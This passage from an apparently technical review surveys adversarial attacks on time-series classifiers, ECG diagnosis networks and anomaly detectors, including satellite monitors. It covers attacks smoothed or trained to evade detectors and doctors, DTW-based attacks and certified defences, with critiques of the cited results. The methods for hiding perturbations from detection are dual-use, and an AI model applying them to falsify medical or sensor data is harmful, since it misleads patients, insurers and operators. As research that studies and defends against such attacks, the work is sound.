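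The method also depends on the boundary having related directions near different inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that if the directions were unrelated, the best universal vector would have to be about as long as random noise. An attacker can check this first by computing the shortest perturbations for a sample of inputs and seeing whether a few basic directions account for most of them. Even if the directions match perfectly, a high fooling rate is not guaranteed. For example, the Coffee dataset has two classes, and if a model separated them with a nearly straight boundary, one vector could change its predictions from Robusta to Arabica or from Arabica to Robusta, but not both.

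## Image attacks run on time-series classifiers and heart traces

Gradient attacks need almost no changes to run on time series, and they fool most of the networks researchers have tried. In 2019 Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked a ResNet, a convolutional network whose filters slide along the time axis, on 85 datasets from the UCR archive. They used FGSM and BIM and changed each value by at most 0.1 standard deviations. FGSM lowered the network's accuracy by an average of 43.2 percentage points, and BIM by 56.9. The same altered series lowered a second convolutional network's accuracy by 38.2 and 42.8 points respectively, even though the attacks had not used its weights.

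Short series and simulated series were the hardest to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, with 24 steps per series, was the second hardest dataset, and in one example FGSM needed a limit of 0.3 to change the label. This follows from the linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, because many small changes add up in the network's score and a short series has room for only a few. Three of the six hardest datasets were simulated. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that people designed these classes to look different, so imperceptible changes are not enough to make a classifier confuse them.

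The Carlini and Wagner attack, which does not cap the size of the change, fooled classifiers on the same datasets. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) ran five attacks against three types of network on 71 UCR datasets in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet in percent, and the last row averages all 71 datasets.

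| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | BIM | Carlini and Wagner (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItalyPowerDemand | 97 | 87 | 86 | 7 |
| CBF (simulated) | 100 | 89 | 87 | 1 |
| synthetic_control (simulated) | 100 | 95 | 95 | 20 |
| Coffee | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ham | 72 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Average | 82 | 36 | 27 | 14 |

The other two attacks were PGD, whose results match BIM's on every dataset, and a version of BIM with momentum. Tariq and colleagues conclude that the Carlini and Wagner attack produces the best adversarial examples. It lowered accuracy the most, but they give no distances for it, and an attack with no limit on how much it changes a series should do best when attacks are compared on accuracy alone. The attack had little or no advantage on datasets like Coffee and Ham, where the other attacks already worked. The results do show that the networks for CBF and ItalyPowerDemand were not robust.

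Accuracy also understates the damage on datasets with two classes, where the fooling rate would have been a better measure. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues did not use the true labels, so their attacks pushed each series away from the class the network had predicted. With two classes, an attack that flips every prediction also corrects the network's mistakes, so an accuracy of 80 percent becomes 20 percent. BIM lowered the network's accuracy on Ham, which has two classes of dry-cured ham, from 80 to 21 percent, so it evidently flipped nearly every prediction. The figures for Ham in the table, 72 and 30, fit the same pattern.

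The Carlini and Wagner attack did worse against recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time and carry a memory forward. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) compared it with their own method on ten UCR datasets. It succeeded on 69.9 percent of the series and changed them by an average of 5.2 percent of the data's range. PGD succeeded on 76.8 percent but changed them by 22.7 percent. The Carlini and Wagner attack has no cap on the size of its changes, so if it fails on three series in ten, it has probably run with too few steps or a poor choice of the weight $c$. The success rate may therefore reflect the settings more than the networks.

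### Anomaly detectors

Tariq and colleagues focused mainly on anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm when sensor data looks unusual. They attacked three of them with FGSM and PGD at a limit of 0.1, on data standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows F1 scores for two of the detectors. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies detected, and a perfect score is 1. In the last column, the attacker had no access to the detector and ran PGD on a simpler substitute model.

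| Detector and data | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED, synthetic data | 0.890 | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.655 |
| MTAD-GAT, Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.719 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| MTAD-GAT, soil moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT, computer servers | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

The Korean Aerospace Research Institute used the third detector, CLMPPCA, to monitor the KOMPSAT-5 satellite. It predicts the next readings and raises an alarm when the prediction error is too large. PGD multiplied that error by up to 42 in one of the satellite's ten subsystems. The detector's developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system, which was offline when the paper appeared.

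FGSM and PGD hardly affected MSCRED when Tariq and colleagues limited the L2 distance instead of the largest change to any value (the L-infinity distance). They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising under L2, but the size of the limit may explain more. When many values change, an L2 limit lets each one change far less than an L-infinity limit of the same size does.

### Why small changes stand out in a line

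People usually see a pixel as a shade and a measurement as a height on a curve. To illustrate the difference, Wang and colleagues changed one pixel in a photograph and one time step in a heart trace from the UCR dataset ECG200, each by 37.72 percent. The changed pixel is hard to find, while the changed time step makes an obvious spike.

FGSM, BIM and PGD are especially likely to leave such marks because each step moves every value up or down by the same amount. Neighbouring readings can therefore move in opposite directions. On a heart trace, this creates tiny square waves that a heart does not produce.

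### Smoothed changes to heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage over time. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) developed an attack whose changes are smooth by construction. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020. The target was a 13-layer convolutional network that sorts recordings from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. The data were 8,528 recordings of about 9 to 60 seconds from a 2017 competition. The network was 88 percent accurate on the three rhythm classes.

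The attack searches over a rough perturbation $\theta$ but adds only a smoothed version of it to the recording:

$$x' = x + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \theta * K_i.$$

Each $K_i$ is a bell-shaped set of weights, and $\theta * K_i$ replaces every value of $\theta$ with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours. The five sets cover between 5 and 19 readings. With a simpler set of weights, ¼, ½ and ¼, if $\theta$ alternates between 10 and −10, each average is 5 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, so the jitter disappears. A long run of 10s stays at 10. The attack computes gradients through the smoothing, so it searches for slow changes that fool the network. Smoothing a PGD perturbation after it is finished might remove the parts that made it work.

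The smoothed attack changed the diagnosis for 74 percent of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For atrial fibrillation, Han and colleagues counted only changes to "normal" as successes, because a missed case can lead to a stroke.

Two doctors, one of them a specialist in heart rhythms, then looked at 250 pairs of original and altered recordings and judged whether both belonged to the same class. On average they said yes for 246.5 pairs, so only 1.4 percent appeared to have changed class. In a second task, they tried to pick out the altered recording in each of 100 pairs. They were right 95 percent of the time when plain PGD had made the changes and 62 percent of the time with the smoothed attack (65 percent for the specialist and 59 for the other doctor). Guessing would give 50 percent, so Han and colleagues go slightly too far when they call the smoothed recordings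 indistinguishable from the originals.

The altered recordings also tended to keep fooling the network after further changes. Han and colleagues added random noise to one of them, smoothed the result and repeated this 1,000 times, and the network was wrong every time. Across the test set, the same treatment still produced adversarial examples for 87.6 percent of the recordings that the attack had altered successfully. The researchers also joined the left half of one altered version to the right half of another where the two curves crossed, and these hybrids fooled the network too. An attacker may therefore succeed without exact control over every reading.

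### Smoothness in place of L2

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, used recordings from the same competition but attacked a 34-layer ResNet. (This is not the group behind HopSkipJump.) They kept the Carlini and Wagner objective, including its logit margin, and replaced the L2 distance with a measure of smoothness:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \operatorname{var}(\delta_2 - \delta_1,\; \delta_3 - \delta_2,\; \dots,\; \delta_n - \delta_{n-1}).$$

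This is the variance of the differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation. The jittery perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) has differences that alternate between −0.2 and 0.2, so their variance is 0.04. A perturbation that adds 0.1 to all five values has the same L2 length, 0.224, but its differences are all zero, so their variance is zero too. Penalising this variance therefore steers the optimiser towards the constant shift, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged.

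A perturbation with a smoothness score of zero need not be constant, although Chen and colleagues write that it must be. Any perturbation that changes by the same amount at every step scores zero, however steep its slope. For example, (−0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2) rises by 0.1 each time. A third version of the attack adds a small multiple of the squared L2 distance, which again penalizes large drifts.

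All three versions were targeted. For every combination of original and target class, the L2 version succeeded on at least 95 percent of recordings, the smoothness version on at least 99.7 percent and the combined version on all of them. The L2 version produced rows of small peaks that Chen and colleagues call almost impossible in a real heart rhythm. They also considered a measure that allows for stretching in time, but each search step took about 12 seconds with it, compared with 0.05 seconds with the smoothness measure.

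They then asked 57 people without medical training which of two altered traces looked closer to the original. Five people judged each comparison. The majority preferred the smoothness version to the L2 version in 81 percent of comparisons, and the combined version to the L2 version in 84 percent. They preferred the smoothness version to the combined version in 60 percent.

The cardiologists' results are less favourable to the new measure. Three cardiologists classified 12 original recordings and 36 altered ones in random order, without knowing which were altered. Each gave every altered recording the same diagnosis as its original, including those made with L2. Chen and colleagues think this is because cardiologists judge rhythm by the intervals between the main peaks, while most of the changes fell in the valleys between them. The cardiologists attributed the small disturbances to instrument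 noise.

This test was too small to detect rare errors, and it covered only diagnosis. The doctors in Han and colleagues' study recognised 95 percent of the PGD recordings when looking for signs of alteration. A jagged trace can therefore receive the same diagnosis and still look wrong to someone who has a reason to check it. Smoothing mainly helps the attacker get past that kind of check.

### Readings without fixed limits

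Chen and colleagues dropped the box constraint, which Tariq and colleagues also consider inapplicable to time series, and searched over $\delta$ directly. An attacker who wants to keep the tanh substitution can take a lowest value $l$ and a highest value $u$ from the data and stretch it to fit:

$$x_i + \delta_i = l + \frac{u-l}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right).$$

Limits taken from data can be too narrow or too wide. Suppose the training temperatures run from 12 to 31 degrees. A genuine test reading of 33 then has no corresponding $w$, and the attack has to alter it before the search begins. If the training data also contain one faulty reading of 300 degrees, the upper limit becomes useless. Separate limits for each time step would be tighter, and Wang and colleagues use the range at each step to measure the size of a perturbation.

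Keeping the image limits of 0 and 1 would be worse, because roughly half the values in a typical z-normalised series are negative, and clipping them all to 0 would destroy much of the curve before any attack began. Tariq and colleagues do not give the limits for their Carlini and Wagner runs, so readers can't tell whether the limits contributed to the large drop in accuracy.

Many sensors have physical limits, but z-normalisation moves those limits to different values in different series. For example, a household without solar panels cannot use less than zero electricity. On a day with a mean of 2 kilowatts and a standard deviation of 1, zero becomes −2 after z-normalisation. On a day with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, it becomes −2.5. An attacker who knows the original readings can therefore work out valid limits for each series, but cannot use the same pair for all of them.

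Normalisation can also undo an attack, because z-normalising removes offset and scale. If the attacker alters the raw readings and the system normalises them afterwards, the constant shift that scores well on the smoothness measure has no effect.

Normalisation shrinks a change to a single reading and spreads it to the other readings. Raising the second value of (−1, 1, −1, 1) by 0.4 gives (−1, 1.4, −1, 1), which has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1.11. After normalisation the series is roughly (−0.99, 1.17, −0.99, 0.81). The second value is only 0.17 higher than in the original, and the fourth is 0.19 lower although the attacker did not change it. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the mean of the altered recording at 0 and its variance at 1, so that normalising it again changes nothing. Another solution is to treat normalisation as the first layer of the network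 and compute gradients through it.

### Training against a detector

A program can also look for artefacts. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, cite a detector from 2020 that recognised FGSM and BIM examples on UCR datasets with up to 97 percent accuracy. Their own attack is designed to fool both the classifier and a detector, which they call a discriminator and train to tell original series from attacked ones. They start training with strong attacks, which are easy to spot, and weaken them by 20 percent at a time until the discriminator's accuracy falls to 90 percent or below.

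Each step of the attack then follows the sign of the gradient of

$$L(f(x), y) - \alpha \log D(x),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss for the true class $y$ and $D(x)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to an attack. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on staying hidden. A second version combines the two terms with a harmonic mean and needs no $\alpha$.

Sokerin and colleagues tested four types of network on six UCR datasets. They measured efficiency as 1 minus the classifier's F1 score and concealability as 1 minus the discriminator's F1 score, so higher values are better for the attacker. For the combined score, they took the harmonic mean of the two in each experiment and then averaged across experiments. The table compares their versions with the plain iterative attack and with SGM, an older attack that penalises differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation.

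| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 | 0.300 |
| SGM | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.570 |
| With discriminator, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.789 |
| With discriminator, weighted sum | 0.744 | 0.878 | 0.786 |

The comparison favours the new attack, which learned to fool the same discriminator that grades it, while SGM never had access to that discriminator. The scores show that an attacker who knows the detector can evade it with little loss, but an unfamiliar detector might do better. Sokerin and colleagues did not ask people to judge the results, and rely on plotted examples for their claim that the traces look more natural.

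The plain attack's low score does not show that every small change is easy to detect. This version of iterative FGSM adds a fixed amount at every step and has no overall cap. Forty steps could move a value by up to 0.2 at the smallest step size, 0.005, and by up to 2 at the largest, 0.05, while Ismail Fawaz and colleagues allowed at most 0.1. The discriminators also had very little training data on some datasets. Coffee has 28 training series, and the discriminator was of no use on it, since the plain attack on the convolutional network got a perfect combined score.

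Only gradient attacks benefited much. Discriminators learned little from SimBA, which changes one randomly chosen time step at a time and keeps the change if it lowers the probability of the correct class. Its scattered changes apparently formed no pattern that the discriminators could detect.

### Perturbations from a generator

*GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, August 2026) trains a second network to generate the perturbation. Once trained, this generator produces a perturbation for each series in a single pass, whereas iterative FGSM with ten steps has to compute gradients ten times. An iterative version, iGENADA, applies the generator several times in small steps. The table shows fooling rates on three two-class UCR datasets for LSTM (a recurrent network), PatchTST (a transformer) and ResCNN (a convolutional network).

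| Dataset | Target network | Iterative FGSM | GENADA | iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| | PatchTST | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| | ResCNN | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| | PatchTST | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| | ResCNN | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| | PatchTST | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
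| | ResCNN | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

Iterative FGSM beat both generators in six of the nine cases, even though each figure for GENADA and iGENADA is the best result from several generator designs. The generator method's main advantage is speed, and Baronov and colleagues report that it was the fastest attack they tested. That could matter to someone altering a data stream as it arrives, but saving a few gradient computations on a stored series of 150 steps is hardly worth training a generator.

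The exception is the LSTM for PowerCons, which iterative FGSM fooled on only 11.3 percent of the series, even though the single-step version fooled it on 36.1 percent. The network's gradients may have been hidden, much as defensive distillation hides them. A test with iterative FGSM alone would have made the network look robust, but iGENADA fooled it on 67.4 percent of the series.

Baronov and colleagues describe the setting as black-box, since the finished generator no longer needs the target network. Training the generator does require the target, because the gradients have to pass through it. In another version, the generator learns to copy stored perturbations from iterative FGSM, but computing those perturbations also requires gradients. Baronov and colleagues also report that generators work on targets with a different architecture, which would help an attacker who can train a substitute.

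The perturbations are large and not smooth. The limit was 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data, three to four times the 2019 limit. The generator trains with a smooth tanh output, but in use the main version of GENADA keeps only the output's sign, so each value moves up or down by the full limit. The same pattern produced square waves on heart traces. Baronov and colleagues acknowledge visible artefacts, say that iterative FGSM's perturbations are sometimes better hidden, and suggest adding a discriminator like that of Sokerin and colleagues.

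### When nobody looks at the data

People never look at most sensor data. Han and colleagues expected consumer devices to produce millions of heart recordings a week, far more than doctors could read. In such a system, the jagged lines an attack leaves would go unnoticed unless a program checked for them.

An attacker who can alter a recording without facing any checks hardly needs an adversarial example, though, because they can replace the recording with one from another patient who has the desired diagnosis. Chen and colleagues point out that heart traces are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so a system that compares new recordings with a patient's earlier ones can detect the swap. A small perturbation leaves those personal features mostly intact. Its size then matters because of the identity check, and the right way to measure it depends on what that check compares.

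People may also examine the recordings later. Chen and colleagues imagine, among other attackers, a cardiologist who alters recordings to get false claims past an insurer's software. If the insurer becomes suspicious and sends the files to an expert, jitter that no program detected could become evidence of fraud. In the abstract of their *Nature Medicine* paper, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, Han, Hu and colleagues likewise advise particular care with recordings when someone has an incentive to cause a wrong diagnosis.

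Sometimes a model's output reveals an attack even when the changes to the input are well hidden. Under attack, the MSCRED detector classified every reading as an anomaly, and operators would notice a constant alarm. Hiding the changes is more useful to an attacker who wants to suppress a few real alarms.

Getting access to the data may be harder than hiding the changes. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reported that the researchers thought the attack would be difficult to carry out on data from a real device because it requires direct access. Han and colleagues proposed that the recording device certify its data and that every later program verify that nobody has changed it. This would stop a smooth, hard-to-see perturbation as reliably as a jagged one, provided that the attacker alters the stored file and not the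 electrical signal before the device records it. ECGadv includes a second attack that alters the signal before recording, where the perturbation has to work even if it starts too early or too late.

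## Attacks that allow for shifts in time

A smoothness penalty keeps jitter out of a perturbation, but the attack still compares two series one time step at a time. In *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) argue that this comparison is wrong for time series. If a person wearing a wristband swings an arm slightly later, the readings describe the same movement, but their Lp distance from the original readings may be large. The paper lists the Carlini and Wagner attack, the boundary attack and universal perturbations among the methods that don't account for this kind of similarity.

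An attack that uses an Lp distance could make two kinds of error on time series. It could miss adversarial examples, because a harmless shift in time counts as a large change under that distance. It could also accept series that really belong to another class, if small changes in value matter more than small changes in timing. A short calculation can demonstrate the first error, but whether the second occurs depends on the data.

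### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) may match one time step of a series with several steps of another before it adds up the differences. For two series $a$ and $b$ of $T$ steps each, it fills in a table with $T$ rows and $T$ columns:

$$M_{i,j} = d(a_i, b_j) + \min\{M_{i-1,j-1},\; M_{i-1,j},\; M_{i,j-1}\}.$$

Here $d$ is the mismatch between two values, for instance their squared difference. Each entry $M_{i,j}$ is the lowest total mismatch from matching the first $i$ values of $a$ with the first $j$ values of $b$. The table starts with $M_{1,1} = d(a_1, b_1)$, and the DTW distance is the last entry, $M_{T,T}$.

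For $a = (0,1,0,0)$ and $b = (0,0,1,0)$, which have the same peak one step apart, the table is:

| | $b_1 = 0$ | $b_2 = 0$ | $b_3 = 1$ | $b_4 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $a_2 = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3 = 0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_4 = 0$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The DTW distance is 0, while the squared L2 distance is 2. The alignment path, which is the route through the table with the smallest total squared difference, matches the first value of $a$ with the first two values of $b$, then peak with peak, and then the last two values of $a$ with the last value of $b$. The diagonal path matches each step with its counterpart, so its total is the squared L2 distance.

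### A random path instead of the best one

The attack by Belkhouja and colleagues, DTW-AR, keeps the Carlini and Wagner logit margin and replaces the L2 distance. For an original series $x$ and a target class $t$, it minimises

$$\max\left(\max_{y \neq t} Z(x')_y - Z(x')_t,\; -5\right) + \alpha_1\, \mathrm{dist}_P(x, x') - \alpha_2\, \mathrm{dist}_{\text{diag}}(x, x').$$

The $-5$ corresponds to a $\kappa$ of 5, so the search continues until the target class leads by 5. The attack uses no binary search for a weight $c$. In the runs that Belkhouja and colleagues plotted, the margin reached its floor early, and after that only the distance terms mattered.

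Using exact DTW here would be slow, as Chen and colleagues found with a similar measure for heart traces. The best path changes as the series changes, so the attack would have to fill in the whole table again at every iteration. DTW-AR instead draws one random path $P$ at the start and keeps it. $\mathrm{dist}_P$ adds up the differences between the points matched along that path. DTW is the smallest such sum over all paths, so a series with a low $\mathrm{dist}_P$ also has a low DTW distance. For a recording of 405 time steps, the full table has 164,025 entries and a path has at most 809. DTW-AR was still slower than the ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack.

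The choice of path decides where the search goes. With the original $(0,1,0,0)$ and the path from the table above, the cost of a candidate is

$$x_1'^2 + x_2'^2 + (1 - x_3')^2 + 2x_4'^2.$$

This is lowest at $(0,0,1,0)$, so the distance term pulls the search towards a peak one step later. Other paths pull it in other directions, so an attacker can get different adversarial examples for the same series by running the method repeatedly with different paths. On five datasets, between 87 and 93 percent of these examples were at least 0.1 away from all the others in L2 distance.

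The term with the minus sign rewards distance along the diagonal, which steers the search towards examples that L2 attacks would miss. Belkhouja and colleagues set both $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ to 0.5 for their attacks. The published algorithm discourages large DTW distances but does not rule them out, because it does not check the final distance against a limit.

The paper also contains a theorem that minimising the cost along a random path gives exactly the DTW distance. This cannot hold in general. For example, if a path matches both the second and the third value of $(0,1,0,0)$ with the second value of the candidate, the candidate with the lowest cost is $(0, 0.5, 0, 0)$, at 0.5. The diagonal path between these two series has a cost of only 0.25, so their DTW distance must be less than 0.5. The attack does not depend on this theorem, because it only needs an upper bound on the DTW distance.

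### Effects on networks and on training

With full access to a convolutional network, DTW-AR produced the chosen wrong class for every series in the five main datasets. The examples also produced that class on networks not used to create them, in 65–98 percent of cases on a recurrent network, depending on the dataset, and in 73–95 percent on a transformer. Training the recurrent network on PGD examples lowered its range only to 55–93 percent. The 95 percent on the transformer and the 93 percent after PGD training are weak evidence that the attack transfers, because both come from AtrialFibrillation, where the recurrent network classified only 26 percent of unaltered series correctly and the transformer only 22 percent.

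Belkhouja and colleagues also used the attack for adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered series as well as ordinary ones. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting convolutional networks in percent. The last column gives the accuracy of the network trained with DTW-AR on DTW-AR examples, and the other columns give accuracy on ordinary series. Random warping is a simpler method that deletes some time steps and stretches the rest to the original length.

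| Dataset | Standard training | With random warping | With DTW-AR | With DTW-AR, on altered series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 40 | 42 | 42 | 82 |
| Epilepsy | 95 | 90 | 98 | 96 |
| ERing | 94 | 90 | 96 | 99 |
| Heartbeat | 70 | 70 | 75 | 96 |
| RacketSports | 86 | 86 | 86 | 92 |

Training with DTW-AR never lowered accuracy on ordinary series and raised it by up to 5 percentage points. Training on examples from each of the older attacks lowered accuracy on at least one dataset. The paper attributes this to L2 perturbations sometimes moving a series into another class. Adversarial training gives every altered series the label of its original, so the network would learn the wrong label for such a series.

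That is a plausible way for training to go wrong, but the experiment does not rule out other causes. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, even though the altered images clearly keep their class. The attacks also differ in ways other than their distance measure. Nobody checked the labels, including those of the DTW-AR examples.

The last column of the table gives another reason for caution. On four of the five datasets, the network did better on series altered to fool a classifier than on unaltered ones, and on AtrialFibrillation it did about twice as well. The attack may leave traces that depend on the original class, and a network could learn to recognise these without getting better at classifying heart rhythms.

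A companion paper offers a cleaner comparison. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, trained networks against the worst perturbations they could find and changed only the distance that penalised those perturbations. One version used L2. The other used a distance based on the global alignment kernel, which combines the costs $d_\pi$ of all alignment paths $\pi$ instead of picking the cheapest:

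$$D(x, x') = -\nu \log \sum_{\pi} e^{-d_\pi(x, x')/\nu}.$$

When $\nu$ is small, the paths with the smallest total distance dominate the sum, and the result approaches DTW. Unlike DTW, it has a gradient everywhere. To save time, the training procedure estimated the sum from 15 percent of the paths.

Networks trained with L2 were clearly less accurate than those trained with the alignment distance on noisy or attacked series from ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports, and about equally accurate on SyntheticControl and ArticularyWR. The test perturbations were Gaussian noise, FGSM and PGD, which don't shift series in time, so the test did not favour the alignment distance. These results are better evidence that the distance matters for training, but the reason is still unclear because the two versions may also have trained on perturbations of different sizes.

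### Did the adversarial examples change class?

Belkhouja and colleagues support their claim about changed classes with WISDM, a dataset of phone accelerometer readings from people doing everyday activities. Some WISDM series from different classes are within an L2 distance of 2 of each other, but PGD and FGSM need a limit of at least 2 to fool a network on more than 70 percent of the series.

The close pairs show that the limit alone cannot guarantee that an altered series keeps its class. If a walking series and a jogging series are 2 apart, a limit of 2 allows the first to be changed into the second. But the pairs do not show that any adversarial example changed class, because an attack moves a series in one particular direction, and few directions lead to a real series of another class. For example, if PGD moves the walking series by 2 at a right angle to the line between the pair, the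 result is $\sqrt{4+4} \approx 2.83$ from the jogging series, further away than the original was.

A few unusually close pairs, perhaps from activities with very similar phone readings, are enough to produce the first figure, while the second describes most of the dataset. The paper also does not state which norm the attack limit refers to. If the limit of 2 applies to each value separately, as is usual for FGSM, a perturbation of 300 values would have an L2 length of about 35, and a change of class would be much more likely. The FGSM and PGD examples in the training experiments had limits below 1, so the WISDM comparison does not explain the loss of accuracy in those experiments.

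Belkhouja and colleagues also proved a theorem about the sets of series that each distance allows:

$$\{x' : \mathrm{DTW}(x, x') \le \delta\} \supset \{x' : \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 \le \delta\}.$$

The diagonal path is one of the paths DTW can use, so the DTW distance never exceeds the squared L2 distance. At equal limits, the attacker therefore has more series to choose from under DTW. But this larger set includes every wrong-class series within the L2 limit and may contain others. The paper's conclusion that DTW has "an appropriate bias" for time series does not follow from the theorem, which counts against DTW when the aim is to keep the class unchanged.

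DTW could still be safer in practice if a much smaller limit were enough to fool a network. That depends on how well DTW separates the classes of a given dataset. In a two-dimensional map of SyntheticControl, series of the same class form tighter groups under DTW than under L2. A nearest-neighbour classifier using DTW gave less encouraging results. It assigned each series the class of its closest training series, and was right for 85 percent of ERing series and 75 percent of RacketSports series, but only 63 percent for Heartbeat, 56 percent for Epilepsy and 38 percent for AtrialFibrillation. The paper gives no such figures for L2, and the closest training series may be much further away than a typical adversarial example, so these results don't show which distance is safer.

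A more direct check is to ask where each altered series ends up. The TSFool attack by Wang and colleagues includes a score for this, the camouflage coefficient:

$$\frac{\lVert x' - m_i \rVert / d_i}{\lVert x' - m_j \rVert / d_j}.$$

Here $i$ is the original class, $j$ is the class the network wrongly assigns, $m$ is the average series of a class, and $d$ is the average distance of its members from $m$. If an altered series lies 3 from the $m$ of its own class, where $d$ is 2, and 4 from the $m$ of the other class, where $d$ is 1, the coefficient is 1.5 divided by 4, or 0.375. When the coefficient is above 1, the altered series is closer to the wrong class relative to each class's $d$, and Wang and colleagues regard the attack as a partial failure because the network's answer is no longer surprising.

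Running this check on the WISDM examples would have been more informative than comparing two distances. It is still a substitute for a correct label, and it has the weakness DTW was meant to fix. For example, the average of $(0,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,0)$ is $(0, 0.5, 0.5, 0)$, a low plateau that resembles neither series.

Experts can judge the class directly, but so far they have done so mainly for heart traces. In the studies by Han and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, doctors almost always put an altered recording in the same class as its original. In the study by Chen and colleagues, they did so even after a plain L2 attack. Small additive changes therefore usually keep the class of a heart trace, which contradicts the claim in its general form.

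There is less evidence from other fields. Tariq and colleagues plotted satellite readings before and after FGSM and PGD, and found the curves largely indistinguishable to the naked eye. This doesn't prove that the altered readings are still normal, since an anomaly detector might be meant to notice deviations that small. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) describes an attack that limits the change to each value in sensor data from a particle accelerator. The attack flipped the predicted class in one stretch of a recording, and the rest was judged visually and semantically unchanged. That judgment covers only one recording and doesn't extend to the attacked stretch.

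### Differences that DTW ignores

DTW can also treat series as the same when the difference between them is what defines the class. Compare the pulse trains

$$(0,1,0,0,1,0,0,1,0) \quad \text{and} \quad (0,1,0,1,0,0,0,1,0).$$

If one series has a peak every three steps and another has the same peaks separated by gaps of two steps and four, their dynamic time warping (DTW) distance is 0, because the path can stretch the short gap and compress the long one. An irregular heartbeat differs from a regular one in the same way, so an attacker whose only limit was DTW distance could turn a healthy rhythm into an irregular one while keeping that distance at 0.

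Belkhouja and colleagues had a related problem with some random paths, which matched a few steps of one series with a great many of the other and produced examples that did not resemble the originals. The researchers therefore excluded paths that pass close to two corners of the table. A common alternative is a warping window, which allows matches only between steps at most $w$ apart. With a narrow window, DTW can still match a slightly late peak, but it can't compensate for a missing second of data. Someone has to choose $w$ for each kind of data, because a value that works for gestures may not work for heartbeats.

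*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents the first certified defence under DTW, using a window of 4 in series of 50 steps. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a certain radius alters the model's decision. This one protects anomaly detectors by adding random noise to a series 1,000 times, scoring each noisy copy and using the median score. A small L2 change can move the median only by a limited amount, which gives an L2 radius $r$ within which the decision is safe with high probability.

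To turn $r$ into a DTW radius, the defence draws an envelope around the series, from the lowest to the highest value within $w$ steps of each point. Another series can move within the envelope and stay at little or no DTW distance from the original, so the L2 radius $r$ gives no DTW guarantee until it exceeds the largest L2 distance possible inside the envelope. For $(0,1,0,0)$ and a window of one step, three of the four values can move by 1 without leaving the envelope, so $r$ must exceed $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The guarantees are therefore weakest for series that vary a lot, and Liu and colleagues found weaker results on datasets with high variance and many channels.

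Their formula also seems to overstate the radius, giving 0.41 for this series and $r = 2$. The series $(1.155, -0.155, 1.155, 0)$ is just over 2 away in L2 distance, but its values leave the envelope by a combined L2 length of only 0.27. The proof relies on this length never falling below the stated radius, so 0.41 is too high.

Liu and colleagues then attacked one detector under a DTW limit of 1. The table shows the F1 scores.

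| Dataset | No defence, no attack | No defence | Defence certified for Lp | Defence certified for DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The DTW-certified defence did best under attack on all four datasets, but the DTW guarantee cannot be the cause, because it is calculated for a finished detector and does not change its decisions. The gain more likely comes from using the median score and from removing noise from the copies before scoring. On UCR-1, the defended detector also scored 0.949 without an attack, far above the undefended one. The limit of 1 is well above most of the certified radii, which averaged between 0.01 and 0.35 across detectors and datasets.

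### Charging for the length of a shift

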